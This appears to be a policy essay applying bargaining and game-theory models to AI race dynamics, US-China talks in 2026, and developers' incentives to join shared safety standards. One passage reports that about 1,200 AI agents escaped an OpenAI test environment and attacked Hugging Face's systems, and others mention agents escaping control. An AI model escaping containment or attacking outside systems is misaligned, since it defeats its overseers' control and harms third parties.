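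In Subversion, no agreement on a pause alone would leave both sides better off. Take a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning and a cost of 2. Without an agreement, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which gives the frontrunner a payoff of 0.57 and the laggard 0.18. Under a joint pause they would get 0.90 and 0.10, so the laggard will refuse. Linkage could help if the frontrunner offered chips or market access worth more than 0.08 to the laggard while giving up less than 0.33 itself. It would have to hand these over gradually, since the laggard could otherwise take them and race anyway.

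These results probably make agreement look easier than it is. In the model, one country still builds superintelligence safely after a pause, and the delay doesn't reduce the benefits. If the delay lowered each country's payoff by more than 0.22, two equal countries with C at 1 would prefer to race. The model also has no option between racing and pausing, such as continuing with more safety work. Roussel and colleagues expect that such an option would be the rational choice in some narrow range of circumstances. Most of what governments are discussing, such as tests before release, falls between racing and pausing.

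### The cost that nobody can measure

The value of C determines which situation the countries are in, but there is no good way to measure it. C is the ratio of the harm from a catastrophe to the benefit of victory, neither of which has ever happened. Without an independent estimate of C, the model can fit any behaviour after the fact, because we can infer a low C whenever a government races and a high C whenever it pauses.

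Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the cost they perceive, and argue that this perceived cost is rising. Their evidence includes the 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit. This shows that concern has spread, but not how much geopolitical advantage anyone would give up because of it, since a person can fear AI and still fear a Chinese lead more.

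Two governments may also perceive different costs, which the paper leaves to future work. If the countries are equal, one government that perceives a low cost is enough to cause a race. Suppose one puts C at 1 and the other at 3. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would have joined a pause, but because the first is racing, it does best to race too.

The cost at which two equals could sustain a pause also depends on the 15% risk. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, that cost would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, even though racing would also add less speed.

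Other theorists doubt that the threat of a severe catastrophe would restrain anyone. Standard investment theory holds that the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the reason to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the fear of coming second removes this effect, so players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The two models make fairly similar predictions when a rival is already racing, because in Roussel and colleagues' version one country's restraint lowers the risk only a little. They differ on whether the threat of a severe catastrophe could sustain a joint pause. A country whose rival has stopped largely controls the risk, so the argument that the catastrophe's size doesn't matter seems weaker in that case.

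In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that supporters of racing rank the possible outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, but reject that ranking. They argue that supporters overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If they are right, W is smaller than governments assume, and it takes less fear to sustain a pause.

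### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The talks between the United States and China are the best available evidence of how the two governments see the race. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the first step, an agreement between President Trump and President Xi to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, made during Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the narrow aim of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

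The two sides held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and produced the incident channel and the plan for a November dialogue, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI. Bessent said future talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

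Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the United States and China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

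After the meeting, Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military operations. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports more general remarks by Xi, who called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and to keep AI under human control. The military understanding has a precedent in Xi and President Biden's 2024 agreement that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

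Neither government agreed to slow down, although the heads of several American developers had publicly called for it shortly before the September summit. Trump's main reason for refusing was the American lead. He told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that critics were raising dangers that "won't happen" (Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026)). After the summit he compared the warnings to other "hoaxes" and said that a country in the lead should not open up its AI to a rival, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

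China's objection was mostly about motive. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive had proposed a slowdown in an essay, which the state-run newspaper Global Times called a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The charge had some basis, since the essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power. Beijing also saw little reason to slow down because it was behind, though catching up fast, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*.

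### Which reservation outcomes fit this record?

Preemption is the natural first guess for what would happen without an agreement. Trump's remarks imply a high W and a low C, and if Chen is right, Xi's W is also high. Two such governments would race, and each would find the race tolerable enough to refuse a pause. They would still agree to an incident channel, because it would barely reduce their chances of winning.

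China's position fits the model well. A laggard gains less from a joint pause because the pause preserves its lower chance of winning. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, China would join a pause only if it put C above 3.1, almost twice the threshold for an equal competitor. A pause that left American chip controls in place would be worth even less to China.

The American position fits the model less well. Trump gave the size of the American lead as his reason for refusing, but in the model a country with a large lead has the least to fear from a joint pause, since it keeps its lead and will probably win anyway. With an 80% chance of winning, the United States would refuse to join a Chinese pause only if it put C below 0.04, meaning it thought losing control of superintelligence was barely worse than losing the race.

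Trump may put C that low, but it seems more likely that he expects a pause to erode the lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the capability gap stays fixed while both countries pause. In practice, the country that is behind could use the time to build chip factories or copy published research. A president might also expect China to cheat. In either case, Washington would be objecting to the terms of a pause and its enforcement, and different terms might change its answer.

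The record also fits Trust, where a joint race is stable too because each government would keep racing as long as it expected the other to. From outside, this looks the same as Preemption. A credible offer from one side to stop if the other did could distinguish the two, but neither government has made one. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries had not yet agreed on basics such as which models to test and how. Talks at that stage reveal little about what either side would accept.

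The dialogue may also have had more to do with trade than with AI. The first round took place inside the trade talks, and the November summit came days after Washington tightened its chip rules. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) that China needed to stop a spiral of new export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping it. If that was the main motive, Beijing gave up little by speaking warmly about AI safety, and its words are weak evidence of how China values the race.

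Public statements are weak evidence. A negotiator who wants a deal still gains by appearing content without one, because a better disagreement payoff brings better terms. Leaders also speak to audiences at home, and a formal treaty would need the US Senate's approval. Trump's statements came before a midterm election in which AI was a major issue. Both governments probably preferred racing to any slowdown they thought they could get in 2026, which is compatible with a wide range of values for C.

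### Countries that cannot build frontier models

Most countries cannot win the AI race, but they would also be harmed by a disaster. On September 21, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission backed the appeal. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

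The call's signatories ask developers to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). They also ask United Nations members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and does not specify those levels. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

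Roussel and colleagues' payoffs can be extended to such a country. If W is 0.7, C is 3 and the two leading countries are level, a bystander gets 0.85 × 0.3 − 0.15 × 3, or about −0.2, when they race and 0.3 when they pause. It therefore gains about 0.5 from their pause, nearly as much as the 0.55 that each racer gains. But the bystander is not racing, so it cannot offer to pause in return. This may explain why the call concentrates on testing, evaluation and a seat in a common institution, which would give its backers some influence over a race they are not in.

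They are weaker still because they depend on the models they want to regulate. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads a campaign on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* treated the shutdown of the model Fable 5 as proof that Washington can switch off the most powerful models overnight. A country in this position can threaten to keep out models that fail its tests. But by the outside-option principle, the threat works only if the country would be better off without those models, which is hard to believe of a small country acting alone.

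Governments with large markets have more leverage, because developers lose more by staying out of them. The European Union can already impose obligations on any company that sells there, and the common standards requested in the call would extend this advantage to smaller signatories if they acted together. Some countries also control supplies that the leaders need. The Netherlands, which backed the call, is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could in principle make access to these machines part of a bargain, though the call does not mention this.

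The signatories can also offer a forum. A week after the launch, Guo said that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which is close to what the call proposes. China might gain from an institution in which the United States is one member among many. For the same reason, the United States would probably want something in return for joining.

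## When is it in a developer's interest to accept a shared standard?

A developer considering a shared safety standard can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. The standard works only if following the rules is better for the developer than staying out (the participation condition) and better than secretly breaking them (the compliance condition).

### Joining, cheating or staying out

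A simple model from August 2026 quantifies this choice. Its author has no formal training in game theory or computer science and chose the numbers for illustration, so they do not describe any real company. The model covers one developer making a single decision. All amounts are in the same unit, which could be billions of euros.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of membership, compared with staying out | 0.48 |
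| C | Cost of following the rules | 0.20 |
| G | Extra gain from secretly breaking the rules | 0.35 |
| H | Cost of hiding a violation | 0.10 |
| F | Loss from a sanction, such as a fine or a lost licence | 1.46 |
| p₁ | Probability of a sanction for a cheat | 0.50 |
| p₀ | Probability of a mistaken sanction for an honest member | 0.06 |
| c | Coverage, the share of frontier capacity that is inside and credibly checked | 0.60 |

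A developer that joins and follows the rules gets V − C − p₀F, where V is the benefit of membership, C is the cost of compliance, p₀ is the probability of being sanctioned despite complying, and F is the loss from a sanction. A developer that joins and cheats gets V + G − H − p₁F, where G is any further gain from cheating, H is the cost of concealment, and p₁ is the higher probability of a sanction. A developer that stays out gets zero.

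The developer prefers honesty to cheating when

(p₁ − p₀) × F > G + C − H.

With the baseline numbers this is 0.44F > 0.45, so the fine must be above 1.023. The developer prefers honest membership to staying out when

V − C − p₀F > 0.

Here that means 0.28 > 0.06F, so the fine F must be below 4.667. Fines matter even to an honest member because inspectors sometimes make mistakes.

The developer joins and behaves honestly only if the fine is between 1.023 and 4.667. At a fine of 0.8, honesty yields 0.23 and cheating yields 0.33, so the developer joins and cheats. At a fine of 5, honesty yields slightly less than the zero it would get by staying out, so the developer stays out. At the baseline fine of 1.46, honesty is better than either cheating or staying out by 0.19.

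The value of membership depends on coverage. The model sets V = V₀ + ΔV × c, where V₀ is the value of membership at zero coverage and ΔV is the additional value at full coverage. With V₀ at zero and ΔV at 0.80, coverage of 60% gives the V of 0.48 in the table. Joining honestly beats staying out when

c > (C + p₀F − V₀) / ΔV,

which comes to 0.36. If less than 36% of frontier capacity is inside the agreement and credibly checked, the developer will not join.

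If coverage halves to 30%, V falls to 0.24 and an honest member loses 0.05. Changing the fine cannot fix this, because even the smallest fine that deters cheating leaves an honest member with a loss. Coverage must reach about 33% before any fine can deter cheating without causing that loss.

If the chance of catching a cheat halves to 25%, the payoff from honest membership is still 0.19, but the payoff from cheating rises to 0.37. This time a larger fine does deter cheating, provided it is above 2.37. But larger fines also increase the developer's losses from mistaken sanctions. At a fine of 2.5, the developer will join only if coverage is at least 44%. Fewer mistaken sanctions would strengthen the incentives both to join and to comply, which makes accuracy unusually valuable to the designers of an inspection system.

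### Why the choice depends on other developers

A safety rule is less of a burden to a developer when its rivals follow it too, as with the American government's 30-day review of new AI models. In the bargaining model, this benefit is added to the value of membership, but subtracting it from the cost C instead would give the same result.

Suppose five developers each hold a fifth of the world's frontier capacity and all face the baseline numbers. The table shows what one of them gets, depending on how many of the other four have joined. The model assumes that outsiders get nothing from the members' restraint, but the last column supposes that an outsider wins customers from the slower members, a gain worth 0.7 times the members' share of capacity.

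| Others who have joined | Join and follow the rules | Stay out, with no gain from others' restraint | Stay out and win members' customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.56 |

If outsiders gain nothing, there are two stable outcomes. Either no developer joins, because one that joined alone would lose 0.13, or all of them join, because one that then left would lose 0.51. The same five companies with the same costs could reach either outcome, depending on what they expect each other to do.

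If outsiders can win the members' customers, each developer does better by staying out, whatever the others do. None of them joins, although each would get a payoff of 0.51 if all five did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as this kind of prisoner's dilemma. The model excludes this case by fixing the payoff from staying out at zero, and I think this omission is its most important weakness.

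### Conditional promises

A conditional promise can move developers from one stable outcome to the other. In the case where outsiders gain nothing, suppose one developer publicly promises to join as soon as any other does. It loses nothing if nobody responds. But a second developer can now expect to be one of two members, and so to gain 0.03 instead of losing 0.13. A third then gains 0.19 by joining, and the rest follow. Because a gain of 0.03 is small, it would be safer for two or three developers to make the promise together.

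In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise has to be stricter. If each developer promises to join only if all the others do, each can choose only between a payoff of 0.51 with everyone in and zero with everyone out. If the promise takes effect with four members, each developer will hope to be the fifth, which stays out and gets 0.56. Requiring unanimity solves that problem but gives the most reluctant developer a veto, which it can use to demand weaker terms.

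Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme for pausing work on dangerous models. In one version, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In another, they share an auditor and all pause if any of their models fails a set of tests. Both versions spare a developer from having to pause while its rivals carry on.

Events in September 2026 partly followed this pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan for slowing frontier development, and the company committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It would give outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and access similar to that of its own risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that "we will do the same", The Indian Express' *Should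 frontier AI development slow down?* reported. Amodei's other two steps would need industry-wide coordination. A developer seems able to bear the burden of hosting evaluators alone, but not that of slowing down.

### When restraint is profitable

Whether developers face two stable outcomes or a prisoner's dilemma depends largely on how dangerous racing is to the developers themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance, from zero to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

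Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with pacing, in which two equally advanced firms move only as fast as safety does. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, that safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed, and that the yearly chance of losing everything is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety. Pacing then gives profit growth of 5% a year, while racing gives 10% minus that chance, so the two are equally profitable when the chance is 5%. If the chance is higher, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each may still be tempted to pull ahead.

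Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is stable but pacing, meaning lasting joint restraint, is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true. In between, both are stable, as in the table when outsiders gain nothing. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm that advances in secret can build a lead before its rival responds.

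The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about harm to the public, pacing would be easier to sustain.

The risk of disaster needed to make safety in a developer's interest depends on what a careless firm can win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which a developer that is always safe earns 59 against a safe rival and 5.4 against an unsafe one. A developer that is always unsafe earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against an unsafe one, unless a disaster leaves it with nothing. When the chance of that disaster is between about 51.5% and 92.1%, it is stable for both developers to be safe, and also for both to be unsafe. Below that range, both choose to be unsafe. Few executives can believe that carelessness is that likely to ruin their company, so a large prize for the winner can rule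 out voluntary restraint even when the danger is considerable.

A serious incident may change what executives believe. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training without an agreement with its rivals. Axios reported that Altman, usually a leading advocate of acceleration, then said that developers might have to pace themselves.

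### Rules that help the firms they restrict

Developers may also want a binding rule because it makes their business partners reliable. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two firms. One makes a general-purpose AI model and brings it to some level of safety. The other then adapts it for a specialized use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue.

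In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50. Each firm then earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in cost, or about 0.19.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the producer, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the producer profit by stopping its own safety work. Without the rule, the specialist would respond by adding only its usual 0.25 and both firms would lose revenue, but now it has to supply the whole 0.49. The producer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

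In Laufer and colleagues' own calculation, the firms renegotiate their shares once they know about the rule. The producer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, and the specialist makes no profit. Safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this one-dimensional model some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some.

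A stronger rule on both firms, by contrast, makes both better off. If the producer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, a third more than without a rule. An informal promise would not achieve this, because once the producer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn the most by adding only 0.25. The specialist would then earn 0.31 and the producer 0.125. The producer can foresee this, so without a rule it does less from the start. The rule prevents this by committing the specialist in advance.

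If the firms keep splitting the revenue and the safety work equally, each does better with a required level between 0.5 and 1.5 than with no rule, and does best at 1. Beyond 1.5, the cost outweighs the extra revenue. Both firms would therefore accept any standard in that range, but a regulator that wanted a level of 1.8 would have to impose it.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) is less optimistic about profits and less worried about backfiring. Tsoy models one AI provider and several competing firms that use its AI, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot. Accidents, such as bad legal advice, cost the firms money, and both they and the provider can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider negotiates an access fee with each firm separately.

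The agencies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Suppose the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay by subscription, and the usefulness of the provider's safety data grows with the square root of its quantity. If the agencies also train the model themselves, the provider buys only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

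A moderate minimum standard for the provider can then raise total profits, because one round of training replaces work that every agency would otherwise repeat. The provider still loses, since it could have chosen that level of training anyway. It would fail the participation condition unless the agencies paid higher fees or the government subsidized it. Very strict standards reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

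Tsoy finds no case in which a minimum standard lowers safety, and attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' results to their simplified costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. If Laufer and colleagues are right, rules that apply only to the companies that use AI models may let frontier developers do less on safety. Neither paper settles how firms would treat catastrophic risks, which Tsoy explicitly leaves out. Customers will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice, but they have less reason to pay for protection from a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

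### What makes membership worth more

A shared standard may protect the whole industry's reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless developer could cause a disaster that ruins business for every developer, just as the Three Mile Island accident did much to turn Americans against nuclear power. A mandatory standard might therefore raise profits as well as safety. But a developer that stays out of a voluntary standard also benefits from the industry's better reputation, so this benefit alone gives it little reason to join, and the most effective incentives are those that only members receive.

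Access to markets is one incentive for a developer to accept a shared standard. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose AI rules meet a common standard. To keep their certificates, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. They chose trade partly because earlier research had found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the trade restriction with the EU's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant systems out of the European market.

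In the example with five developers, suppose exclusion from certified markets reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.3 times the members' share of capacity. The outsider's gain from winning customers then falls from 0.7 to 0.4 times that share. If the other four developers are members, the fifth gets 0.32 by staying out and 0.51 by joining. The game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma and again has two stable outcomes, and a developer will join once two others have. The penalty grows with membership, so it is weakest at the start, when an incentive to join is most needed.

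This also explains why the first members matter so much. Scholefield and colleagues expect other countries to have a powerful incentive to join if the United States and China adopt such a system. A group of small countries that adopted it alone would mostly cut itself off from the best models. Trager and colleagues also propose licences for large training runs, with cloud companies refusing to serve developers that lack one. This could directly affect even a developer with few customers in certified countries.

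Legal certainty is worth most to a developer that already faces several sets of rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that American federal law require frontier developers to test their models, publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. In return, federal law would override state law on the safety matters it covers, while states could still regulate matters such as child safety. California and New York already require some of this, so the additional cost to a developer is less than the cost of the full list, and a single national rule might even save it money.

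A law could also protect developers that follow the standard from some lawsuits after an accident. In the model, this raises V for members and leaves the payoff from staying out unchanged. But it may also weaken members' incentive to do more than the standard requires. In Tsoy's model, larger penalties for accidents lead to more spending on safety, so removing them would presumably lead to less. Partial protection, which a developer loses if it has been reckless or has hidden a problem, would weaken this incentive less.

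### Permission to coordinate

Competition law can make it risky for a developer to join a shared standard in good faith. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as rivals restricting output or innovation. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem earlier, in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

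This risk works like a mistaken sanction, since it falls on members that follow the rules. If joining brought a 5% chance of a judgment costing 2, honest membership would be worth 0.1 less. The coverage a developer needs before joining would rise from 36% to 48%, and in the example where outsiders gain nothing, it would wait for two other members instead of one. A promise to slow down if a rival does would not avoid the problem, because it is also a form of coordination.

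Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that developers did not need to wait for one "to begin the work", according to The Indian Express. American officials were mostly sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allowed some cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

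Whether a waiver is necessary probably depends on the standard. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. That statement is a good precedent for sharing test methods and incident reports, but Mondaq notes that it does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or on release dates. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have helped, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them when the newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* discussed the gap. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* was still asking contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

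Legal uncertainty therefore favours standards on testing and reporting over limits on the pace of development. Developers can adopt the milder standards at little legal risk, but a government may need to require the strictest ones, or at least approve them first.

### Standards that keep rivals out

Critics of the antitrust waiver sought by the AI industry suspect that the largest developers want rules because rules hurt smaller competitors more. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the industry's largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

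This could follow from the participation condition. Suppose a new company would gain 0.096 from membership at the baseline, a fifth as much as an established one, but would face the same compliance cost of 0.20. It would lose by joining. It can stay out if membership is voluntary, but if it needs a certificate to sell its products, it has to leave the market, and the established companies can take its customers. They might therefore support a costly standard that did not improve safety.

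Established companies can also influence a standard's details. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a developer that helps set a safety threshold can affect whether, and when, a competitor's model passes it. The features that make a standard effective, such as tests before release and exclusion from markets, would also make it useful for blocking competition.

A large developer's support for a standard is therefore weak evidence either that the standard is good or that the support is a ruse, since the firms in Laufer and colleagues' model seek regulation because they cannot otherwise rely on each other. Looking at who would bear the burden helps in judging such support. Anthropic's offer to host evaluators burdens Anthropic first. Fixed paperwork for every company that wants to sell a model would fall hardest on new companies, unless the rules were lighter for smaller companies, as the EU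 code's are.

Limits on pace could favor either the leader or its rivals, depending on their design. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader that is too far ahead of safety knowledge waits while its rival catches up. A cap on model capability would have a similar effect, because it would stop the leader and let others close the gap. A limit on how fast each company may improve would keep the leader in front.

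## Which common standards have developers signed, and which have they refused?

The safety texts a developer signs and refuses are better evidence of what it would accept than general praise for safety. Since 2024, the largest developers have had four main texts to sign or refuse.

| Text and date | Signatories | Main duties | Outside checking | Penalty | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
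| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed its limits | Left largely to each company | None | DeepSeek and Alibaba |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI for the safety chapter only | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect models from theft, report incidents | Independent evaluators, with exemptions; the EU's AI Office | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Meta |
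| White House Accord, September 29, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, oversight by a board committee | An external auditor or evaluator | None | Microsoft and Amazon |
| Paris Call, November 9, 2026 | Anthropic, Cohere, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and four other companies; six governments | Disclose capabilities and known risks, be able to shut models down, report serious incidents | Qualified independent experts; a public store of results | None announced | Google and Meta; the United States and China |

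Among the large American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed all four texts. Google and Microsoft each signed three, but the one Google did not sign differs from the one Microsoft did not sign. Meta signed only the first and third.

### Seoul and the European code

The Seoul commitments came from a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Twenty had signed, so at least eight had missed the deadline, for which the commitments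 set no penalty.

The EU code, which is backed by the AI Act, drew the first public refusal. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign. He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but rejected those on transparency and copyright, calling the copyright rules overreach.

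By refusing to sign, Meta gave up only a convenient way of proving compliance, because the AI Act binds it either way.

### What the developers offered each other

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a common standards body before Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that Amodei thought the most effective route was to regulate every American frontier developer, with compulsory transparency, third-party audits and permanent embedded evaluators.

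Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied "Dario is right," which did not commit xAI to do anything. Sam Altman's promise to host evaluators at OpenAI mattered more because it gave Anthropic a reason to expect that its main rival would accept the same burden.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the project on September 15. The companies tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents and work out what developers' voluntary promises mean in practice. The working group disagreed about whether the authority should also test models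 itself. Some members thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had too few resources to test them thoroughly.

The authority is modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion ends its business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The three developers first wanted federal oversight too. Asianet Newsable reports that the White House told them to find an industry consensus before the government got involved, and the partnership stalled. The developers then went ahead without the government. Unlike a broker expelled from FINRA, a developer expelled from the new authority could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or a later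 law required membership.

In late September the companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Candidates for chair reportedly included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. A well-connected chair would make sense for a body that still hopes for a government role.

### One page at the White House

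The consensus that the White House had asked for arrived within days. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the Accord and circulated the draft. The idea came from a conversation with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who helped to gather support before the executives met President Trump for lunch. Meta was the only large American developer that had refused to sign Europe's code. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, the party that makes the first offer gets better terms, and Zuckerberg was in much the same position because he had a draft ready a few days before the lunch.

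The Accord describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

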